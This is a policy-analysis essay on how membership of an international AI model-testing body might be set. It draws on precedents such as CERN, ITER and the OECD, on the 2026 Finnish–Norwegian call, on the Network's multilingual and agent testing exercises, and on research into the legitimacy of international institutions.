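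About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN before the invasion of Ukraine, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). By 2024, CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russia affected fewer than 500. Around 90 found posts at institutes elsewhere and could stay, while roughly 100 doctoral students kept access to their data for a year to finish their theses. CERN and its partners also had to replace Russian contributions worth 2.3 million Swiss francs a year, plus equipment for upgrades worth 50 million francs in total. CERN's research director, Joachim Mnich, thought the experiments had mostly passed on the departing scientists' skills, but said science might suffer in some cases.

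CERN still allows Russian citizens to take part if they work for institutes in other countries, so the rule depends on a scientist's employer rather than their nationality. CERN also kept its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, on the grounds that the institute is an international organisation. Existing work could continue, but the two could not start new projects, and only scientists already involved could participate.

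Critics find this exception hard to defend. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on one of CERN's experiments, told Physics Today that Russia supplies nearly 80% of the Dubna institute's budget and 93% of its staff, and that Dubna collaborates with at least 78 sanctioned Russian institutes. Supporters want to keep one channel open for after the war. Sasha Glazov, a physicist originally from Dubna, worries that young Russian scientists may go to China instead or put their skills to military use.

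CERN's exception for the Dubna institute survived partly because of a voting rule. A June 2024 proposal to exclude the institute needed a two-thirds majority and fell short. Only Hungary clearly opposed it, but Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* reports that many other countries abstained. The agreement with Russia, by contrast, would have renewed automatically for another five years if CERN had not given notice, so CERN could let it expire without expelling anybody.

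ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, shows how much these arrangements matter. Its members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Many of the governments that cut Russia off at CERN still work with it at ITER. ITER (2026) reported that its director-general signed a new agreement with Russia's Kurchatov Institute in June 2026.

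Governments can't easily remove Russia from ITER. A Russian official in charge of his country's contribution told TASS that the founding agreement has no procedure for expelling a partner. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions* gives the same explanation, citing Euronews. Russia's departure could also leave the reactor without parts that nobody else had prepared to make. Russia's share of the construction costs is 9.1%, and members deliver nine-tenths of their contributions as finished components, systems or buildings, according to ITER.

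The founders of an AI testing body that included China would face a similar choice. Fixed-term agreements would make it easy to remove China after a crisis, which might reassure Washington enough to accept China as a member. But they would also make the body most fragile just when rivals needed it. Dividing the work so that each member supplied something essential would help hold the body together, but it would also let any member obstruct it.

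### Do clubs naturally widen?

People who want to start an AI testing body with allies often expect it to grow later. Amodei's proposed coalition would begin with democracies and ideally end up including everyone. ICH, the Basel Committee and the chemical testing system all did grow, but slowly. ICH opened to the world after 25 years, Basel after 35 and the chemical system after 16. If the Network moved as quickly as the fastest of these, it would open in 2040.

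The OECD has grown much less evenly than its chemical testing system. In 2004 a working group on enlargement proposed four criteria for new members, including "like-mindedness" and being a "significant player". The first is close to an alignment rule and the second to a stake rule, and the OECD wanted both. In 2007 it opened membership talks with Chile, Estonia, Israel, Russia and Slovenia. All but Russia joined in 2010, and the OECD put Russia's talks on hold in 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea.

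Also in 2007, the OECD began closer cooperation with Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa "with a view to possible membership" (OECD, 2017). Nineteen years later, none of the five had joined, though all are significant players. Members didn't necessarily keep them out, because membership brings obligations that a large developing country may not want. But Brazil, India and South Africa did become full participants in the chemical testing system. They could agree with the OECD on how to inspect a laboratory without first settling whether they were like-minded in general.

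The successful cases also all left the most sensitive decision with national governments. An ICH member still decides which drugs to approve, bank supervisors apply the Basel standards under their own laws, and Germany can ban the pesticide. The seismologists worked out how to detect explosions but had no power to stop one. Admitting a rival is less risky when the rival gets no say over such decisions. These precedents are therefore much stronger support for a body with wide membership that compares methods or results than for one that could restrict a dangerous model, as Ryan proposes.

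Newcomers also had something the founders wanted. China had a huge market for medicines, and the Soviet Union had a large territory for seismic stations. Kenya could offer an AI testing body people who can find failures in Swahili, but if the founders cared little about those failures, Kenya would be in a weaker position than China was with ICH.

These examples probably make widening look more common than it is, because institutions that lasted are easier to find out about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments start twenty technical clubs. Ten do useful work, attract applicants and survive, and eight of these admit outsiders. The other ten achieve little, attract no applicants and stay closed, and nine of them disappear. Someone who studies the eleven survivors will find that 73% widened, when the true figure for all twenty is 40%. They would also miss any club that collapsed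 because it admitted a rival.

In early 1958, an American committee studied how to monitor a nuclear test ban, and in its report it considered a system of 24 inspection stations in the Soviet Union, according to Console. That summer, experts from both blocs met in Geneva and agreed on the outline of an international monitoring system. Their governments then argued over inspections for years, and the treaty they signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests.

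## Could states without frontier developers form their own testing body?

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal for AI testing that does not wait for Washington and Beijing. The governments that signed it do not lead AI development, but many are middle powers, meaning they have diplomatic or economic weight. A treaty on nuclear tests, by contrast, had to wait for Washington and Moscow because they had most of the weapons.

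### The Finnish–Norwegian call

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the President of the Republic of Finland, asks companies for mandatory testing before release, with "qualified evaluators granted sufficient access to assess risks". It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation. It also asks UN member states to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems reach certain levels of capability.

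Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. OpenAI had made the same comparison in May, but wanted the United States to lead. The call doesn't name a leader. It also doesn't explain who decides which evaluators are qualified or how much access is sufficient, and those would probably be the hardest points to negotiate. Hindustan Times (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and sets no technical thresholds.

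The signatories want an institution that all UN members would help to design, and did not propose a testing body of their own. A separate body would be a fallback if the United States or China blocked that institution, so it matters who signed and what they could do by themselves.

### Does the list reflect stake or alignment?

The call had 22 signatories at its launch: 21 leaders and ministers from 20 countries, and the president of the European Commission. The countries were Norway, Finland, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among those missing. More than 30 political leaders had endorsed the call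 by the end of October.

Political alignment explains the list poorly. The list includes democracies and non-democracies, and Kazakhstan belongs to both the American-led Pax Silica and China's WAICO. Only half of the Network's ten members signed at the launch.

Stake explains somewhat better which countries signed. The 20 signatories produced one of the 88 notable models that the AI Index counted for 2025, a Canadian one. So most of them use frontier AI and could be harmed by it, but don't build it. But the same is true of India and Japan, which didn't sign, and of most other countries.

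The simplest explanation is that nobody selected the members. The statement is open to leaders of any country, so the list shows who was willing to sign and, probably, whom Stubb and Støre could reach in time. Eleven of the 20 countries are in Europe, not counting Türkiye, and none is in Latin America.

A state could stay off the list and still support testing. On 9 November France's president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety. The leaders of Britain and Japan and the US Treasury secretary took part, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Governments, developers and researchers promised a common framework for evaluating models, building on the Network's work, and a public collection of non-sensitive results. Developers also promised to help qualified independent experts test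 their systems. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that seven companies were involved, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

### Pooling evaluators and testing released models

Sharing staff and laboratories would be easiest for the group, since it needs money and specialists but no developer's permission. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American testing centre's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. The 20 launch countries could match that with $4 million each a year, which even most of the smaller ones could afford.

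But the American centre has tested unreleased models on a much smaller budget, because the leading companies are American and have signed agreements with it. A well-funded laboratory in Helsinki would not have that advantage. Developers could also hire away its best evaluators, and the US government could offer one or two member states a private deal that made the shared laboratory less useful to them.

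The laboratory could certainly test models after release. It could run open-weight models itself, as CAISI does with Chinese ones, and use closed models as an ordinary customer. The results would help governments decide which models to use, a choice they already face. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes countries choosing between closed American systems and open-weight Chinese ones, without developing or fully controlling either. An evaluator in Kenya or Moldova can't do much about how those models are built, but can tell a health ministry which of them gives dangerous answers in the local language.

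A developer that disliked the results could close the testers' accounts or stop publishing its weights. Governments can also block access, as the US government did in June when it barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. Testing after release also comes too late for the worst dangers, because nobody can recall published weights.

### Tests as the price of entry to a market

To see models earlier, the group would need a way to pressure developers. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed one in October, in a commentary that PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises. Middle powers would open their combined markets only to companies that met agreed safety requirements, including pre-deployment testing and independent audits.

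Let *V* be the profit a developer would lose in a year if the group shut out its model. Let *C* be the cost of the tests and any delay, and *p* the chance, in the developer's view, that the governments would really enforce the ban. The developer does better to accept the tests if

*p* × *V* > *C*

Suppose that *C* is $200 million. With invented figures for *V*, the developer's decision looks like this:

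| Markets taking part | *V* | Developer accepts if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| The whole group | $2 billion | 10% |
| Half the group | $1 billion | 20% |
| One medium-sized country | $250 million | 80% |
| One small country | $50 million | Never |

The cost is the same in every row because the developer has to pass only one set of tests, provided that all the countries accept it. This is the main reason to act together. A small country that makes demands alone will probably lose access to the model, while a large group can persuade the developer even if the developer doubts the group will follow through.

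The group that signed in September is smaller than the one LaForge and Orr envision, which includes India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's member states. Of the five non-EU countries, only South Africa was on the launch list. Brazil co-founded WAICO in July, and Japan and South Korea belong to Pax Silica, so such a market coalition would have to recruit from both camps.

The EU is the obvious place to start, since its AI Act already contains binding rules for frontier developers. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, thinks governments should concentrate on such laws. He told the news agency AWP that a world agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. In his view, the EU and the United States could already hold developers responsible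 by enforcing existing law, with prison sentences or fines in the billions. Britain would be a less useful partner for now because it has no dedicated AI law to attach the condition to. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that its government wants an international agreement before it introduces one.

Rather than leave the market, a developer can take the cheaper option of releasing the model at home first and in the group's countries a few months later, after the tests. The group's companies and hospitals would then have to wait for a tool that might help them defend their networks, while attackers elsewhere could already be using it. Britain's work and pensions ministry had to take services offline in November after an attack that the prime minister said AI had enabled. A rule about what companies may sell in Britain does little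 to stop an attacker who uses a model somewhere else, and it doesn't cover models that developers use only internally.

The American government could respond more forcefully. It could tell companies not to submit their models, as it briefly did with Britain's institute, and then it would no longer matter whether a developer thought submitting was worthwhile. It could threaten tariffs. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* argues that Washington has already used its lead in technology to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain. Or it could divide the group by rewarding some members. In June the G7 discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies access to advanced American models, and a government hoping to be selected would be more reluctant to ban one.

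Washington also has something to lose. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports Macron's argument that nobody will buy American AI if they fear it could be shut off at any moment. If he is right, each time the United States uses access as leverage, it loses a little of that leverage because buyers start looking for alternatives, though these are mostly Chinese.

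The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for projects, mentions another source of leverage, the middle powers' place in the chip supply chain. The Netherlands, which signed the September call, could exert strong pressure by cutting off supplies of ASML's chipmaking machines. But this would hurt one of the country's most important companies and invite retaliation from a military ally, so it is hard to imagine the Dutch doing it to gain the right to run safety tests.

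### A neutral evaluator

The Astralis Foundation also suggests that middle powers could serve as independent evaluators and as neutral parties who verify agreements. They would need the trust of both rivals, the United States and China, and market power can't secure that trust. Either country could end the arrangement by refusing to let the inspectors in.

China might reasonably question the neutrality of the 20 launch countries, since 11 belong to NATO and Australia is also an American ally. Singapore is a more promising candidate. It has already brought American, Chinese and other researchers together to agree on priorities for AI safety research, and an institute there has led joint tests. A small team from countries like Singapore might be acceptable to both the United States and China even if the full group of signatories was not.

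The group would also struggle to be both a neutral evaluator and a gatekeeper. If these governments had just threatened to shut an American developer out of their markets, the developer would be reluctant to show them an unreleased model. They could give the two jobs to different offices, but the US government might not see much difference between the offices.

### Like-minded partners or both major powers?

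Canada has mostly argued for working with friends. In October its AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern secure, democratic technology. The Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026) lists possible work on computing capacity, frontier models designed for safety, and wider safety initiatives. The government's similar *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026) refers to "trusted partners" and to reducing dependence on others' technology.

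The European Council on Foreign Relations made a similar case in February for a club of the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. It estimated that the United States and China host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, and that in 2024 they released 73 cutting-edge models while all other countries released 13. The club's members would share the cost of catching up.

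These are plans for building AI, and it makes more sense to choose like-minded partners for that. Governments that train a model together have to share its secrets and trust each other not to steal them. Comparing scores on a model that anyone can download requires much less trust. Canada seems to accept this distinction, since its prime minister signed the September call along with leaders from Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates.

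Britain has chosen a more ambitious role. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly in September that he wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" for "a single set of global principles and standards" on frontier AI, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. This may be why he stayed off the Finnish–Norwegian list, because a broker who has already signed one side's demands is less useful to the other. Britain could also have preferred to lead its own initiative.

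In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) called Britain's absence from the joint statement noticeable and urged it to help middle powers coordinate. In December, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argued that Britain should use its G20 presidency to secure global guardrails against loss of control, and that it would need the United States and China on board. Britain can do both for a while. But if Washington refuses to sign anything strong, Britain will have to decide whether to go ahead with the middle powers or weaken the text until the Americans accept it.

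Britain has a respected institute, but Beijing has reasons to doubt that Britain is an impartial go-between. The institute tested Kimi K3 jointly with the Americans and needs Washington's goodwill to get access to American models. Washington may not want a go-between either. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, though he spoke more warmly of "joint guardrails" after meeting Xi in November.

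A March report from Chatham House (2026) described international coordination as close to impossible because the United States and China put national advantage first. It advised governments to prepare for a crisis that might change those priorities. The two countries have since agreed to an AI dialogue and an incident channel, so that judgment now looks slightly too strong for talks, though it still looks about right for joint testing.

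### Geneva in June, Manchester in November

Britain's plan for 2027 centres on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree at their summit on 27 and 28 November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

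None of these guardrails would create a testing body, but the third would need evaluators with access to models. Burnham has offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute is also due to publish proposed international standards before a G20 meeting in Florida in December 2026. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait until the Manchester summit to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

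It isn't clear how many countries he expects to join. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the government wants to use the presidency to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing". Unlike a single set of global standards, such a coalition can start without the United States or China.

LaForge and Orr want the middle powers to organise earlier, at the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. These countries would arrive with a shared safety agenda and clear international red lines for frontier development. If that worked, they could spend the next five months trying to get the same terms into the Manchester Compact.

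Many of them would have to do so from outside the G20. Only five of the 20 countries that launched the September call are full members: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye. Eight others have some representation through the European Union or the African Union. The remaining seven will need an invitation from Burnham to take part in the G20. They include Singapore, the most plausible neutral evaluator, and Norway, which helped to start the call.

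## Does a narrow membership make test results less sound or less accepted?

A government that Burnham doesn't invite to Manchester can still read the results of other countries' tests. It might object that the testers missed something, perhaps because none of them spoke its main language. Or it might agree that the tests were good but refuse to rely on them because it had no part in choosing what to test. Better testers could resolve the first objection without any change in membership, but good testing alone may not resolve the second, which is about authority.

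### What the Network's joint tests found

The Network has published three joint testing exercises, starting with a 2024 pilot on Llama 3.1 405B. The two from 2025 are more useful here because members divided much of the work by language.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether a model's safeguards work in languages other than English. The test started with about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). Members translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Singapore's institute ran them on two models and used a third model to judge each response. People who knew the languages then checked the third model's judgments.

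On average, the human checkers accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English. Jailbreaks were the biggest weakness. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to them only about half the time. There were exceptions, such as privacy, where English did worse than several other languages.

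The Japanese results are the clearest example of what a narrow group of testers could miss. On one set of 400 prompts, the automated judge marked 41 of a model's responses as unacceptable. The Japanese checkers agreed about all 41 and found another 40. A body with no Japanese speakers would have reported about half the failures. The checkers could see the judge's verdicts as they worked, which probably made the gap look smaller if it influenced them at all. In Swahili, the judge marked a response beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as not a refusal.

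The next exercise tested AI agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that, on tasks concerning fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the larger of two models passed 46% on average and the smaller one 23%. An agent could fail by doing something harmful, refusing a harmless task or getting stuck, so the scores don't measure how often the agents behaved dangerously. Two automated judges disagreed with the human checkers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. Disagreements were generally most common in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. In one case, the judges treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

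A separate part of the exercise tested how well agents could hack. The testers changed settings such as the randomness of a model's answers and the amount of text it could produce, to see which affected the score. Most made little difference, and the choice of benchmark mattered far more.

| | Multilingual test | Agents: fraud and leaks | Agents: hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | One large closed model, one smaller open-weight model | Two open-source models |
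| Languages | 10 | 9 | No comparison of languages |
| Size | About 700 prompts, fewer in some languages | 156 tasks per language | 119 tasks |
| Who ran the models | Singapore, with extra tests by Australia and Japan | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Britain, the EU and Australia |
| Repetition | One run for most languages | One run | Ten attempts per task |

The exact scores for each language deserve little weight. With 156 tasks, a gap of two percentage points is about three tasks. Translations varied in quality, and one person checked all the Telugu responses in the multilingual test. Checkers sometimes changed their minds when they reread a response. Vij and colleagues and Seah and colleagues both treated better methods as the main aim and the scores as secondary.

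The automated judges' errors are more worrying, because most evaluators will use automated scoring to handle large numbers of responses. In its July 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to check such scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. An evaluator whose staff speak only English can't do that for a model that people will use in Swahili.

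### Could hired experts have supplied the same benefit?

A narrow membership has mostly not stopped the Network from testing models in the languages of non-members. Canada's institute covered Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. Australia covered Mandarin with help from Data61, part of its national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Most speakers of these four languages live in China, Iran and India, none of which is a member. Canada and Australia could cover them because both countries have immigrants and researchers who speak them.

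Researchers outside the Network have covered many more languages. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes AfroBench, a project by the African research community Masakhane that compared models in 64 African languages. The Network's three exercises covered two African languages, Swahili and Yoruba. Even a testing body with universal membership could not have a representative for every language, so it would have to hire or borrow speakers.

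Checkers also need to know local law and culture, not just the language. The Canadian checkers judged Cantonese responses by the laws and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to get the models to breach copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. But the poem's copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so the request was legal there and the test didn't work. A checker in a country with longer copyright terms could reasonably have marked the same response as a failure.

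A member can also question what the test is about. Kenya's institute wrote ten of the fraud tasks for the agent exercise, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation. A Kenyan consultant could have written the same tasks, but only if someone had decided to hire one and ask about fraud, and people who don't know that a problem exists are unlikely to pay anyone to study it. This is the best technical argument for varied members rather than varied staff, though it is modest so far, since Kenya contributed only about 6% of the tasks.

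The argument is weaker for hacking tests. Three well-equipped members ran them, Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results, and nothing in the findings suggests that a Brazilian or Indian team would have caught a mistake. Extra teams are useful for repeating each other's work, but a competent team from any country can do that.

Small groups can also investigate problems that a larger group has noticed. In the agent exercise, members found that agents had trouble handling sensitive data even when nobody was trying to trick them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) then investigated the problem together.

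None of the exercises compared a narrow group with a wide one, so they can't show how much each extra member helps. An experiment could measure this by having three teams test the same model with the same budget. One team would come from three countries, another from the same three countries with hired speakers of other languages, and the third from ten countries. Independent judges would count the real failures each team found. If the team with hired speakers did as well as the team from ten countries, there would be little technical reason to add members. For now, the evidence for having varied testers is much stronger than the evidence for having varied member states.

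### Why people accept an institution's authority

Even a technically perfect test is of limited use if governments ignore it. Political scientists call this a problem of legitimacy, which can mean either that people accept an institution's authority or that they have good reason to accept it.

In his work on the European Union, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf argued that an institution can earn legitimacy through the participation of the people it governs or by solving their problems. By the first standard, a testing body should involve the countries its decisions affect, which is close to the all-affected principle. By the second, it should catch dangerous models, and who runs it matters less.

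In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane argue that a legitimate institution respects basic human rights, does more good than the feasible alternatives and sticks to its own aims and procedures. It also needs the continuing consent of democratic states and has to give outsiders enough information to challenge what it does. They meant this as a middle ground between the consent of governments, which they thought was too weak a test because many governments don't represent their people, and full global democracy, which they thought was unrealistic.

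A testing body with ten members could meet all of these conditions. It would fall short if a wider body were feasible and would clearly do more good, so the answer depends partly on how well each would work in practice. The condition about outsiders is also hard for testers to meet, because they have good reasons to keep some of their methods secret.

These arguments concern what should make an institution legitimate. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, tested what changes people's confidence in one. In late 2016 they surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Some read a short positive description of an international organisation, for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public. Others read no description. Everyone then rated their confidence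 in the organisation from 0 to 10. Because the descriptions were assigned at random, they probably caused the differences in confidence between the groups.

Across the UN's work on conflict, its work on climate change and the International Monetary Fund, every kind of description raised confidence:

| What the description was about | Average rise in confidence |
|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.528 |
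| Efficient decisions | 0.460 |
| Open decisions | 0.425 |
| Equal sharing of benefits | 0.383 |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.368 |
| An equal say in decisions | 0.256 |

The largest effect, about half a point, is similar to the gap between people's confidence in the UN Security Council and in the IMF. The smallest came from an equal say in decisions, the description closest to the question of membership. When Dellmuth and colleagues looked at conflict, climate and the economy separately, an equal say had no statistically significant effect in any of them. In climate policy, none of the six descriptions did. (Splitting the data leaves fewer people in each comparison, so a real but small effect could easily disappear.)

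People seem to care somewhat about wide membership, but perhaps less than about whether an institution works openly and gets things done, so wide membership may win less public trust than some expect. However, Dellmuth and colleagues cite research by Tana Johnson, who found that people see organisations as less legitimate when powerful states have special privileges such as vetoes. A testing body whose leading members decided everything might have the same problem.

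Gampfer (2016), in *Minilateralism or the UNFCCC?*, came closer to testing membership itself. He studied public support for "climate clubs", small groups of countries that agree to cut emissions together. In a conjoint experiment, nationally representative samples in the United States and India judged invented agreements whose features varied at random. He found that small-group approaches tended to get low public support, but that their design could raise it, especially when they combined benefits reserved for members with sanctions against non-members.

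Amodei's proposed coalition partly resembles that design, since it would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. But while sanctions may persuade American voters to support a club, they seem unlikely to win acceptance or trust from the excluded countries that have to pay them.

Falkner (2015) is more optimistic about small groups, arguing that climate clubs can help restore the legitimacy of the global climate system because shifts in power have slowed the wider negotiations. An institution that includes everyone but achieves little also loses support. If the Network's tests visibly prevented a disaster, governments outside it would probably trust it more than a universal body that was still discussing its rules.

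Applying any of this research to AI testing is an inference. The UN and the IMF already include nearly every country, and Dellmuth and colleagues varied what people were told about how these bodies worked, not about who belonged to them. People have to pay for climate agreements, while a test result mostly gives them information. The people whose acceptance matters also differ from the average survey respondent. An official at the Kenyan health ministry deciding whether to rely on a Singaporean test, for example, knows more and has more to lose from being wrong.

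Researchers know less about such people. In *Explaining elite perceptions of legitimacy in global governance*, Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg (2021) surveyed 860 elites from several countries and sectors about three international organisations, and described this as the first systematic comparison of its kind. A similar survey about AI would be cheap and very useful. It could show officials the same test report, vary only the list of countries behind it, and ask whether they would act on the findings. Ryan's claim that excluded states are unlikely to cooperate is plausible but untested.

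### How much have developing countries been left out?

The most quoted figures on exclusion concern declarations. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites a survey of 40 countries, the Global Index for AI Safety, in which only six had signed all five major international declarations and initiatives on AI safety. It also cites a United Nations count in which 118 of the UN's 193 members, most of them in the Global South, had taken part in none of seven larger initiatives on governing AI.

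The figure of six out of 40 overstates the problem, because it treats a country that signed four of the five the same as one that signed none. Some governments also choose not to sign, as Britain and the United States did with the statement from the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

The figure of 118 is much stronger evidence because it counts countries with no involvement at all. The UN also found that only seven countries had joined all seven initiatives, but no more than seven could have, because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers. The figure of 118 still doesn't distinguish countries that wanted to join from those that had other priorities, and signing a declaration about AI requires much less of a country than testing a model does.

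The World Internet Conference argues in its report for a system centred on the UN. Researchers from Beijing and Cambridge led the work, and most of the contributors are Chinese. The report also has at least one number badly wrong, putting private American investment in AI in 2024 at $10.91 billion, about a tenth of the figure in the Stanford index it cites. None of this makes the UN's count wrong, but it is a reason to check the original sources before relying on the rest of the report.

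Exclusion from declarations matters here only if it makes countries less willing to accept what the insiders produce. Adan gives two examples from trade, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement. Rich countries led both, and she thinks both faltered because excluding other countries created mistrust. That may have contributed, but the decisive opposition came from insiders. France withdrew from the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament voted down the counterfeiting agreement in 2012, after protests that were partly about secrecy.

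She also gives counterexamples. Many countries have copied the EU's data protection law, which they did not help write. A global minimum tax began with discussions in the OECD and the G20 and later won the support of more than 130 countries. Outsiders can evidently accept rules written by a small group, at least when they benefit. A company that wants European customers has to follow European privacy rules anyway, so its government loses little by adopting similar ones. Accepting a test result brings no such benefit unless a country with a large market requires it.

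### A seat without the means to use it

If exclusion is a problem, adding members may not solve it. A country can have a seat in a testing body but no staff to send, no computing power to run a model and no say over which tests the others choose. Suppose the Network doubled to twenty members, and the ten newcomers only translated prompts that Singapore had chosen and would later score. The Network would cover more languages and look more representative, but the newcomers couldn't check the results or test for a danger that didn't interest Singapore.

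Something like this has already happened among the current members. Adan and colleagues used published records to work out what each of the ten members did in the three joint exercises. They distinguish authority over design (what to test and how to score it) from authority over infrastructure, which includes computing power, money and access to models. The institutes that led each exercise had both.

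Kenya's role in designing the exercises grew. It checked and analysed Swahili responses in the multilingual exercise, and in the agent exercise it was one of only two members outside the leading institutes to contribute new tasks. Both reports name Kenyan staff as authors. But there is no record that Kenya ran a model in any of the exercises. The leading institute ran Kenya's fraud tasks and scored them with its own tools.

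Canada has no record of running a model either, so poverty can't be the whole explanation. The documents don't show whether the two countries wanted to run models. An institute with a small staff could sensibly leave that work to Singapore and spend its time on languages, where it can contribute more.

Adan and colleagues also looked at twelve African evaluation projects, including Kenya's work in the two exercises of 2025. When African researchers controlled a project's design but not its infrastructure, they never had more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The more practical finding is that all twelve projects depended on resources that would run out, such as research grants or free credits from cloud companies. A team may therefore be able to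 evaluate this year's model but lack the resources to evaluate next year's.

The computing power for a single study may not cost much. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group, used about 20 hours on advanced chips for a study of speech recognition. A South African team built and tested a benchmark with university hardware, some rented computing and no outside funding. Both projects were small, and testing a frontier model's hacking ability would cost far more. But the Network could probably afford to let Kenya run its own Swahili tests on a model that anyone can download. According to Adan and colleagues, Kenya's institute already has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but appears to lack dedicated computing power.

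They recommend that every participant in a joint test get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work and be free to publish what it finds. This would do more for Kenya than adding ten members would. It would also make membership more expensive for the others and raise the risk of a leak if the model is unreleased.

A country can check results for public models without being a member. Vij and colleagues put their prompts and scoring methods into Moonshot, an open-source testing toolkit, and both models they tested are free to download. Officials in Tanzania who doubt the Swahili results can repeat the test if they have some computing power. UK AISI reports that the Network's members agree tests should in principle be repeatable, because this gives people confidence in the results.

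Tanzania can't repeat a secret test of an unreleased model, so it has to trust the institutes that ran it. It would probably trust them more if someone from a similar country took part. Membership is therefore likely to affect acceptance most for the tests that developers and governments have the strongest reasons to restrict to a small group.

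## Can one body apply different membership rules to different tasks?

A membership rule that suits testing a public model in Swahili may be wrong for secretly testing an unreleased one. Several researchers have therefore proposed admitting more countries and varying what each may do.

### Tiers for countries

In their 2024 proposal for the Network, Adan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggested three tiers of membership. Core members would be countries with strong computer security and an established AI safety institute or equivalent body. They would vote, lead working groups and see everything members share. Associate members would mostly be countries whose governments are just beginning to work on AI safety. They would join working groups and see some of the shared material, but would not vote. Observers, which could be other governments,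 companies, universities or individual experts, would advise on particular projects.

A small secretariat would organise the work. Countries with the most developed institutes, probably Britain and the United States, would have permanent seats on it, and one to three other core members would fill the remaining seats in rotation.

Adan and colleagues saw two ways to include China. Its government could become an associate, much as Britain invited Chinese officials to only some sessions at Bletchley Park. Or the Network could leave the government out and admit institutions as observers, such as the Shanghai AI Lab and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank inside the industry ministry that runs its own evaluation platform. Members could try this in a working group with a fixed end date. If it went badly, any problems would end with the project, and members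 would know more about whom to invite next time.

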